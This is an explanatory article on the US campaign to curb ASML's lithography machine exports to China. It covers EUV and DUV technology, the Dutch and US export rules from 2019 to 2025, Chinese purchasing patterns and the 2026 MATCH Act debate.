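# The US campaign to stop ASML selling chipmaking machines to China

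## The machines, the export rules and the sale blocked in 2019

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. It is the only seller of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's machines out of China, first the EUV machines and later many of the older ones that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). American officials argue that chips made with these machines would strengthen China's armed forces and its artificial intelligence. The campaign began with a single EUV machine that ASML never shipped. China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had reportedly ordered it.

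### What a lithography machine does

A lithography machine is essentially a projector. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that light passes through a blueprint of the pattern, called a mask, and the machine's optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Engineers wash away the soft parts of the coating and use what remains as a stencil for etching channels, depositing metal or altering the silicon's electrical properties. *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021) reports that complex chips go through some of these steps dozens of times and that a wafer can take several months to finish.

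AI chips rely heavily on this step because their computing power depends on how many transistors fit on a piece of silicon, and smaller transistors also use less energy. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, July 2024) reported that all of the most advanced AI chips then on the market contained semiconductors made with EUV. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, uses it. But EUV prints only a small part of such a chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, it handles a few critical layers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Immersion DUV machines, the generation before EUV, print most of the rest, so a factory for advanced AI chips needs both types of machine.

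The finest pattern a machine can print follows from a short formula, which ASML calls the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines, and the half-pitch is half of that. Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the mask design and the chemistry of the coating. Engineers try to lower k1, but its physical minimum is 0.25.

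An immersion DUV machine uses light of 193 nanometres (nm) and puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. At a k1 of 0.3, which is demanding but workable, it prints a half-pitch of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nm. An EUV machine with light of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33 reaches 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. The EUV pattern is about three and a half times finer because the wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than offsets an aperture four times smaller. The choice of k1 matters a good deal to the export rules, so the results for three values follow.

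| Machine | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | At k1 = 0.30 | At k1 = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV (193 nm, aperture 1.35) | 36 nm | 43 nm | 50 nm |
| EUV (13.5 nm, aperture 0.33) | 10 nm | 12 nm | 14 nm |

Light of 13.5 nm is very hard to make and steer. Air absorbs it, so the process runs in a vacuum, and no lens is transparent enough, so the machine guides the light with mirrors. De Chant explains that the machine makes the light by dropping tiny beads of molten tin into a chamber and hitting each one twice with a laser, 50,000 times a second. The first hit flattens the bead and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML spent more than 20 years and about 10 billion euros bringing the technology to market, while its competitors gave up one after another.

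### Multiple patterning and overlay

Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for a generation of chipmaking, not measurements of anything on the chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, the tightest metal lines have a pitch of 40 nm on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 28 nm on its 5-nanometre process, which are half-pitches of 20 and 14 nm. A single EUV exposure can print lines at either pitch, which a single immersion exposure cannot do even at the physical limit of k1.

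Chipmakers reached this limit before EUV was ready. The industry's roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), put the limit of a single optical exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm. Chipmakers got around it with multiple patterning, which builds one layer of the chip from several exposures. A factory can print every second line and then the lines in between, which reduces a half-pitch of 43 nm to about 21 nm. In a self-aligned version, it prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and keeps the film as a finer set of lines. Doing this twice divides the pitch by four. SemiAnalysis calculates that an immersion machine could reach the 28 nm pitch this way at a k1 of 0.391, well above the limit.

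The limited resolution of immersion machines does not by itself prevent a factory from making 7-nanometre or even 5-nanometre chips. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and SMIC has since done the same.

Making advanced chips without EUV takes extra work. Graphien, a chip-industry veteran writing under a pseudonym, says in the primer *Litho World & Commerce* (2023) that the 7-nanometre generation needed three to four passes through the machine for each of a handful of critical layers. Tom's Hardware puts the total at up to 34 patterning steps without EUV. Every pass takes up machine time and risks spoiling the wafer. If each pass left 98 percent of the chips good (an invented figure), printing five critical layers once each would leave about 90 percent of the chips working, while four passes per layer would leave about 67 percent.

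SemiAnalysis considers the expense less of an obstacle. It estimates that doubling the lithography cost of a 14-nanometre-class chip would add only about 19 percent to the cost of a wafer, an increase that Chinese state subsidies could cover. But the estimate is for an older generation of chips, and it measures the cost per wafer. If fewer chips on each wafer work, the cost per working chip rises by more than 19 percent.

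Much of the lost yield results from errors in overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one exposure with the last. When two exposures share a layer, a misplaced second exposure changes the gap between neighbouring lines, and lines that touch can ruin the chip. The tolerance is a few nanometres. Factories normally send a wafer through any machine in a matched set, which keeps production flexible but, according to Graphien, nearly doubles the overlay error compared with using one machine throughout. A factory can improve accuracy by keeping a wafer on one machine, measuring more often, or stripping off a badly placed pattern and printing it again. All of these methods tie up equipment. Reprinting 30 percent of the work, for example, takes 30 percent more machines. A chipmaker with enough money and immersion machines can therefore make up for some of the precision it lacks, which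 is why overlay figures later entered the export rules for DUV.

### Who can stop a Dutch export

A company in the Netherlands needs a licence from the Dutch government to export anything on the European Union's list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The list combines those of four international regimes, according to the Dutch official gazette (Staatscourant, 2021). The regime that covers lithography is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty countries, including the United States and the Netherlands, agree on which technologies to control. The EU adopts the regimes' updated lists in full each year (Staatscourant, 2024), but the exporter's own government still decides whether to grant a licence.

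The wording of the export control list's entry for lithography explains why the first fight was over EUV alone. The version in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) covers machines that use a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or can print features of 45 nm or less. EUV machines meet the first test. Immersion DUV machines meet neither, because they use a wavelength of exactly 193 nm and the rule, which fixes the k factor at 0.35, calculates their smallest feature as 50 nm. Real immersion machines can print smaller features than that, and Graphien gives 38 nm as the practical minimum. If the rule had set the k factor at 0.3, the list would have covered them.

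Under the US de minimis rule, a foreign-made product, such as a Dutch machine, falls under US export law if its US-made content exceeds a set share of its value. For many high-technology goods bound for China, the share was 25 percent, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020 and still the main account of the episode. On a machine priced at $150 million, US-made parts would have had to be worth more than $37.5 million. Two sources told Reuters that the US Commerce Department had audited the EUV machine to see whether it met the threshold, and one of them said it did not.

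That finding left Washington with no direct legal power to block the sale. It could still restrict the American parts, because a shipment of parts from the United States to the Netherlands is an American export. American officials raised this with the Dutch, but there is no sign that they acted on it. Washington later gained direct legal power over sales of some machines by cutting the threshold to zero (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*).

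### The licence of 2018 and the American lobbying

SMIC placed its order in April 2018, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019), the report that first made the matter public. ASML has never named the customer. The Dutch government granted a licence for the sale in 2018, and Reuters' sources say the American campaign began after that decision. A former senior US official told De Chant that the lobbying started earlier, almost as soon as SMIC placed its order.

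Over the following months American officials looked for a way to block the sale outright and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, some of them at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. According to De Chant's source, the Americans also sought assurances from Japan that it would not sell next-generation lithography machines to China. Japan's Nikon and Canon are ASML's only rivals of any size. According to *Dutch Dilemma*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, a senior American official warned the Dutch in 2019 that a good ally would not let China buy such a machine, and pointed out that ASML depended on American components.

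On a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale, three sources told Reuters. In public Pompeo said only that allies should not "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", and did not mention chip equipment.

ASML's licence expired on 30 June with the machine still undelivered. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a Dutch book by two Bloomberg journalists, says the report put Chinese chips several generations behind Western ones and warned that an EUV machine would let China close the gap in one step, severely damaging the American military lead. The book also describes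 an open threat that the United States would withhold a laser needed for the EUV machine if the Dutch chose wrongly. The laser is made only by Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML had bought.

Accounts differ on President Trump's part. Reuters could not establish whether Trump mentioned ASML to Rutte, while Baazil and Koc write that the message now came directly from the president. Their book draws on more than a hundred background interviews, which readers cannot check. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* called claims in a new Dutch book about the company highly inaccurate. The claims it singled out concern an alleged offer to act for a government and alleged breaches of agreements, not the White House meeting.

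The firmest evidence comes from the Dutch foreign ministry's public database of the export licences it grants. Reuters found there that the licence had expired unused on 30 June and that the ministry had granted no new one in the next eight weeks, the normal period for considering a renewal. When it published, Reuters had only unnamed sources for the talks, Pompeo's request, the intelligence report and the audit. The database does not record reasons, so it cannot show that the pressure was why no new licence followed. Reuters wrote only that the pressure "appears to have worked".

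Accounts of the American pressure at first relied on anonymous officials, but the American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, soon confirmed publicly that it existed. On 17 January 2020 DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) quoted him as saying, "We have made it very clear to the Dutch." China's ambassador had said the same week that Beijing did not want the Dutch to give in. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told De Chant that "left to their own devices" the Dutch would have approved the licence. This is an outside judgement, but it fits the Dutch approval that is the only decision on record from before the lobbying took hold.

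### A Dutch decision, with no American ban

The Dutch government stopped the sale by withholding the licence. No American rule blocked this machine, although people often say that the United States banned the sale. Baazil and Koc write in their introduction that America "forbade" ASML to sell its machine to China, but in their own account of the White House meeting, officials asked and threatened because they could not forbid it. CEPA's claim that the Netherlands "suspended" the licence is closer but still inaccurate, because the licence ran out.

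There may never have been a formal refusal either. ASML applied again and was still waiting for an answer in January 2020. In February 2021 it told De Chant that the Dutch government was still processing the request and that it could not ship the machine until the government had finished. Leaving the application open had advantages for a government caught between its main ally and a large customer, because it kept the machine in the Netherlands without publicly refusing Beijing.

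ASML lost little from the blocked sale at the time. It had a backlog of at least 42 EUV machines in early 2021, so other buyers were waiting. It also kept shipping immersion machines, which the control list did not cover, to China, and China's share of its revenue rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 18 percent in 2020.

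## Dutch limits on older machines from 2023, and China's stockpiling

The United States could not easily stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China, because the shared control list did not cover them and they contained too little American technology for US law to apply. Between 2022 and 2024 it overcame both obstacles by persuading the Dutch to limit exports and by rewriting its own rules. Chinese chipmakers had plenty of warning and bought heavily throughout this period.

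### From factories to machines

The US Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 required exporters to have a licence to send anything covered by US law to a Chinese plant making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips above set thresholds. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a plant, whatever equipment it used.

None of the technical criteria in the rules covered ASML's lithography machines. Dutch machines below the de minimis threshold for US content were still outside US law, so ASML could keep selling immersion machines even to the plants that the rules targeted. But it had to tell its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out which customers the rules covered. American toolmakers had no such exemption, which gave Washington a commercial as well as a strategic reason to get the Dutch and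 the Japanese to join the controls.

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They never published a text, so outsiders can judge it only by what the Dutch and Japanese governments did next. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced controls on the "most advanced" immersion machines. ASML had not received a definition of that phrase, but in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* it correctly took it to mean the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July.

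The Dutch government put the machines on a national list. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so a quick change to the shared list was unlikely. EU law allows a member state to control further goods for reasons of public security. According to a parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications portal, other member states could then copy the measure, but probably not many would do so at once because few countries have such equipment.

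### The Dutch test of 2023

The ministry published Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence for a lithography machine with a wavelength of 193 nm or more if the machine meets two conditions:

- It can print features of 45 nm or less.
- Its "dedicated chuck overlay", meaning the overlay when the same machine prints both patterns, is 1.50 nm or less.

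The Dutch rule has the same 45 nm limit as the EU list but sets the k factor at 0.25 instead of 0.35, which lowers the calculated feature size of an immersion machine to about 36 nm. A "dry" machine, which has air between the lens and the wafer, cannot have an aperture above 1, so its calculated feature size cannot go below about 48 nm and the rule does not cover it. In practice, the first condition limits the rule to immersion machines, and the second narrows it to the newer ones.

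ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the company would need licences to export the NXT:2000i and later models. The Dutch rules did not cover the next models down, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which have overlay figures above 1.50 nm.

The regulation does not mention China and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), applies to every destination outside the EU. But the trade publication Bits&Chips, in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, reported that the government was generally expected to reject applications for Chinese customers. TiPost's *ASML* (2023), a Chinese news report, nevertheless quotes an ASML statement that the government had granted the licences the company needed to continue these exports from 1 September. ASML could fill existing contracts until the end of the year, so Chinese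 buyers had almost ten months between the March announcement and the effective cut-off.

### The American rule of October 2023

The United States was not satisfied with the Dutch measure, according to a Reuters report cited by Bits&Chips. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department issued a rule for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, which includes the 1970i and 1980i. The rule cut the de minimis threshold to zero for machines sold to plants making advanced chips, so any American content brought a Dutch machine under US law. ASML said the rule affected "a limited number of advanced production facilities", and a Chinese factory making older chips could still buy the same machine without an American licence.

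The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country put the same machines on its own control list, which gave the Dutch government a way to regain control of the decision.

| Rule | Test | ASML immersion machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| US, October 2022 | Type of factory | No model as such |
| Dutch, September 2023 | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later |
| US, October 2023 | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, for advanced factories | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
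| Dutch, September 2024 | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, for any factory | NXT:1970i and 1980i |

### The licence revoked in late 2023

On 1 January 2024 ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had "recently" revoked part of a licence covering 2023 shipments of two of the newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The government must therefore have acted before the end of 2023, although many accounts date the revocation to January. ASML said that the decision affected "a small number of customers in China" but did not name them or say how many machines were involved.

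A few weeks before the year-end cut-off, American officials asked ASML to cancel some scheduled deliveries, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* repeated Bloomberg's report that the licence withdrawal followed American pressure, and put the price of each machine at 80 to 90 million euros. Cancelling five machines, for example, would have cost ASML some 400 million euros in sales. The company expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

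The Dutch regulation lists three specific grounds for revoking a licence: false or incomplete information, a breach of the licence's conditions, and foreign and security policy. Neither the government nor ASML has suggested that the company did anything wrong, so the third ground is the likely one. The government had only let a licence expire in 2019, whereas this time it withdrew one that was still valid.

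The government had let ASML complete its Chinese contracts until the end of the year, so the revocation took away only the last weeks of that period. Washington evidently thought the few machines due in those weeks worth a direct request. DutchNews.nl reported that the Dutch broadcaster NOS found the timing odd because a formal ban on exporting the machines took effect on 1 January anyway, but the regulation contains no such ban. Beijing responded to the revocation by telling the Netherlands to "respect the law".

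### Pressure over servicing in 2024

By then Chinese factories had many immersion machines, which need spare parts, software updates and calibration to keep working. In the spring of 2024 American officials began asking allies to restrict this servicing. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, travelled to the Netherlands in April, and Reuters reported that he would ask the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China.

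The Dutch government announced no general ban that year. It already had some control over servicing, because the 2023 regulation also requires licences for specially designed parts and for the software and technology needed to use a listed machine. The ministry could refuse individual licences without a new law or public announcement. In August Bloomberg reported that the government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse at the end of the year. The prime minister, Dick Schoof, replied that talks were continuing and that his government would also weigh ASML's economic interests.

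### The Dutch take over the licences

On 6 September 2024 the ministry published an amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), which extended the export license requirement to machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. It took effect the next day. The Dutch had used the exception in the American rule, and ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses to export the 1970i and 1980i.

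ASML called this a technical change and expected no financial effect. As written, the Dutch rule is broader than the American one because it covers these machines whatever kind of chip the buyer makes. But the ministry expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that. Sales can also still go ahead with a licence, and in October 2025 heise online's *Lithography systems* still described one version of the 1980i as a machine that ASML could sell to China.

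The Dutch have changed the rules twice since then. From 1 April 2025, under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), exporters also need licences for:

- tools that find defects of 21 nm or less on a patterned wafer
- certain tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
- software that optimises the masks for DUV machines
- equipment that raises the output of a listed machine by 1 percent or more.

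These additions make it harder for a factory to compensate for a machine with poor overlay.

The second change moved the newer machines, those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, to the EU's common list, so all member states must now control them. They have been on the list since 15 November 2025, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The 1970i and 1980i remain under the Dutch national rule alone. The Dutch government has shown no wish to go further at American insistence. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said of the MATCH Act, a pending US bill with much wider limits, that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

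### How much China bought

ASML reports its Chinese business in two ways, which news reports often confuse. System sales cover only machines, while total sales also include servicing and upgrades, of which China buys a smaller share than it does of machines. For the third quarter of 2025, ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* correctly gives China's share as 42 percent of system sales. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, applies the same figure to total sales, which would overstate China's purchases by roughly 800 million euros.

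| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales | ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% | €21.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | €27.6 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €28.3 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | – | €32.7 billion |
| 2026 (January forecast) | – | about 20% | €34–39 billion |

China's total purchases from ASML rose from about 2.9 billion euros in 2022 to 10.2 billion in 2024, and none of this was for EUV machines. ASML (2026) reported 12.0 billion euros of DUV system sales for 2025, plus 0.8 billion for measuring and inspection systems. China accounted for a third of all system sales that year, about 8.1 billion euros, which was more than 60 percent of ASML's sales excluding EUV machines and servicing.

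The quarterly shares of system sales show when the buying took off.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 2024 | 49% | 49% | 47% | 27% |
| 2025 | 27% | 27% | 42% | 36% |

### Rush, backlog or ordinary growth

The jump to 46 percent came in the quarter when the Dutch rule took effect, and at first sight it looks like a rush to beat the deadline. Chinese customs data support this for the last weeks of 2023. Bloomberg calculated from the data that China imported $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands in December, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. That is close to half of what ASML earned from machines sold to China in the whole fourth quarter.

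There was hardly any slump after the cut-off, though a rush to beat it should have produced one. ASML's system sales to China went from about 2.2 billion euros in the last quarter of 2023 to 1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2024, after the cut-off, then rose to about 2.8 billion by the third quarter. China's share rose from 39 to 49 percent between the first two of those quarters even though its purchases fell, because other customers cut back much more. The deadline probably changed which machines Chinese buyers took and in which month, but it does not explain three years of high sales.

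Old orders explain a good part of ASML's sales to China in 2023 and 2024. ASML told investors in 2023 that it had filled less than half of Chinese demand over the previous two years, and that most of the machines it was now delivering had been ordered in 2022 or earlier. This explanation suited the company because it made the sales look less like an evasion of the coming rules. ASML's order figures are consistent with it, though they are not broken down by country. Customers ordered 56.9 billion euros' worth of machines in 2021 and 2022, while total sales, including servicing, were only 39.8 billion. In 2024, machine sales of 21.8 billion exceeded new orders of 18.9 billion. When other chipmakers postponed deliveries, Chinese customers who had been waiting could move up the queue.

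An early order date does not rule out stockpiling. By 2022 Chinese chipmakers had seen the EUV sale blocked and had good reason to expect more restrictions, so they may have placed some of the early orders as a precaution.

The backlog is a weaker explanation for 2025. In late 2024 ASML expected China to fall back to about 20 percent of total sales the following year. Instead, ASML's *2025 Annual Report* describes DUV sales in China as stronger than anticipated, while demand for mainstream chips elsewhere "remained weak". Weak demand elsewhere raises China's share even if China buys no more machines, but Chinese purchases also stayed high in absolute terms, at only about a tenth below the 2024 peak. Sustained buying on this scale looks more like equipping new factories than stockpiling. Most of those factories make older kinds of chips, which the Chinese government wants produced at home.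 Their owners may have ordered sooner because they feared further limits, but it is impossible to tell from sales figures how much of the buying was due to that fear and how much to ordinary expansion.

ASML again forecast a drop in Chinese sales for 2026. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2025 that they would "decline significantly" from a very strong level, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). In January, according to MarketBeat, Fouquet put China's share of 2026 sales at around 20 percent, in line with its share of the order backlog. Based on ASML's total sales forecast at the time, that would be 6.8 to 7.8 billion euros, well below 2024 but more than twice the 2022 figure. The share is falling partly because fast-growing EUV sales to other countries are raising the total.

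In October 2026, ASML still expected about 20 percent, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Fouquet also told investors that Chinese demand remained strong and that factories under construction would support it in 2027 and beyond.

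## The arguments for and against cutting off more machines

ASML's ability to keep meeting that demand depends largely on the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill, which the US Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would stop nearly all sales of immersion DUV machines to Chinese-owned factories. It would also bring ASML's servicing of machines already in China under American control, unless the Dutch government imposed equivalent limits first. The Dutch did most of what Washington asked between 2019 and 2025, but they are openly fighting this bill.

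### What the bill covers

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim lead the Senate version, which the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, backs. Ricketts's office says the aim is to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment "that they cannot build themselves" (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

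As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers equipment that China does not produce in high volume and at a standard comparable to the market leader's. Officials would draw up the list, but the bill puts some items on it from the start, including all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the overlay distinction in the current Dutch and American rules.

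The bill would add few models to the controlled list, because the Dutch already require a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm. The larger change would be in how officials treat applications. The Dutch government can approve a sale, whereas the bill as introduced prescribes a "policy of denial".

The bill would ban listed equipment throughout China, except for deliveries to existing foreign-owned factories. For factories making advanced chips, it would also bar anything else that US law covers or could be made to cover, down to spare parts. The same bar would apply to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment and to five Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says the bill would designate these five as restricted by statute.

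The definition of servicing covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether on site or remote. As introduced, the bill would have ended all such work on immersion machines in Chinese-owned factories, including factories that make only older kinds of chips.

Allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt controls with "the same practical effect". American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking verifiable steps to comply. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Dutch would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. If an ally missed its deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the ally's equipment. An ally that complied later could get those controls lifted, but Washington would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding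 that the ally had weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

### From a House committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. Baumgartner offered a milder text for that session, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies 240 days and replaced the policy of denial for new machines with a presumption of denial, which leaves room for exceptions. ASML would need a licence to service machines, but the text no longer required officials to refuse it. The substitute also replaced the phrase about overlay with a reference to an entry on the American control list, and removed one of that entry's technical limits. The removed limit is apparently the overlay figure, so the substitute seems to cover the same immersion machines.

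*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures often try to attach them to it. The MATCH Act's supporters tried this in the autumn. They gained support in November after reports of suspected Chinese espionage involving the chip company Nvidia, although the case had nothing to do with lithography.

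Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the congressional negotiators. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott had agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence package. Faisal also wrote that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban.

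| Term | As introduced, 2 April | House substitute, 22 April | Package as reported, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | – |
| Sales of listed machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Restricted |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no set policy | US permission needed |

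Faisal's article is a second-hand summary on a small technology site, but the change is plausible because the House substitute had already included it in April. Not all press accounts reflect the change. On 7 December, Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, still described the bill as barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold.

The difference could matter a great deal to ASML, depending on who grants the licences. An administration could approve repairs at factories making older chips and refuse them at SMIC's advanced plants. It could also refuse every application, which would have the same effect as the original ban without requiring a vote. ASML might also need both American and Dutch licences for a single repair, since the Dutch already require them for some parts and software.

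As of 7 December, Congress was due to vote later in the month. The measure could still fail, even with the negotiators' agreement. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a bill on AI chip exports from that year's defence package.

### The case for a wider ban

The sponsors argue that existing controls still leave China with the machines it most needs. Without EUV, a Chinese factory can make advanced chips only through multiple patterning on immersion machines. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a broader claim in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026): "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips."

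Two days before the committee session, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to press the administration to act. In the letter, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026), he said ASML planned to begin shipping some of its DUV machines to China as early as that autumn. According to Bloomberg Government, chips made with these machines may go into phones, electric vehicles and AI applications.

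That range of uses is the main reason for a ban covering the whole country. The American rule of October 2023 applies only to factories making advanced chips. But an immersion machine can print both older and advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have limited means of checking what a Chinese factory does with one after delivery. Ricketts' office calls such gaps "entity-specific loopholes". A countrywide rule removes the need to judge each buyer's intentions, but it also blocks buyers who don't plan to make AI chips.

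Supporters also argue that a sales ban does nothing about the machines China bought during three years of heavy purchases, and that banning servicing is the only remaining way to reduce what Chinese factories can do with them. Without maintenance, a machine gradually loses accuracy. Multiple patterning depends on accurate overlay, so a poorly maintained machine would probably become useless for advanced chips well before it failed at simpler work.

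The sponsors also have an open commercial motive. American toolmakers work under stricter rules than their foreign competitors, and Ricketts' announcement promises to "level the global playing field for U.S. tech". *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, refers to closing the "allied gap". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets. This motive does not weaken the security argument, but it helps explain why the sponsors are so insistent that allies adopt the same limits.

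### What ASML and Beijing say against it

ASML's main argument is that a cutoff would help its Chinese competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push them to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On this argument, a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested domestic machine. If it can't, it has to buy from a Chinese supplier, which gains a guaranteed customer and the factory experience it needs to find and fix faults.

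The bill partly answers Dassen's claim about how fast China would develop its own machines. It covers components as well as complete machines and bars sales to Chinese toolmakers, so it is meant to deprive them of foreign parts just as their home market opens up. The House substitute mentions lasers, optics and deep ultraviolet light sources among the parts that officials should consider. Supporters can add that China was already paying for a domestic machine before this bill existed and would not stop if ASML kept selling. Neither point refutes Dassen's claim. A cutoff could give Chinese toolmakers more customers but fewer good parts, and it is unclear in advance which effect would be stronger.

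ASML also has an interest in the outcome. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. This is about as much as ASML expected to earn from all its Chinese business in 2026, so it is best read as an upper limit. Darroch reports a narrower estimate from JP Morgan, which cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese demand for the company's less advanced machines to dry up. ASML could survive either loss. Quell notes that it reported record sales of 11.7 billion euros and a net profit of 5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The financial cost gives the Dutch a reason to object, but it is weak evidence about whether the ban would work.

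Beijing objects that the controls disrupt normal trade, and it protested when the Dutch revoked part of ASML's licence in late 2023. The bill's breadth is the best support for this complaint, since most of the Chinese factories that have been buying immersion machines make older kinds of chips, and the ban would cover them too. Supporters can reply that this is unavoidable because the same machine can make both older and advanced chips.

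### Servicing as a form of control

A lithography engineer writing under a pseudonym objects to the servicing limits, arguing that ASML's presence keeps Chinese factories dependent on it for parts, software and expertise. If ASML left, the engineer says, the owners of some 350 machines could copy them without risking a service relationship.

This objection is more serious than the loss of sales, because someone who shares the American goal can still object to the method. A chipmaker that relies on ASML's engineers has little need to learn how every part of the machine works. After a cutoff it would have to learn, and it would have strong reasons to share what it found with Chinese suppliers. As long as the servicing continues, Washington and The Hague can also threaten to end it, which they could no longer do after a cutoff.

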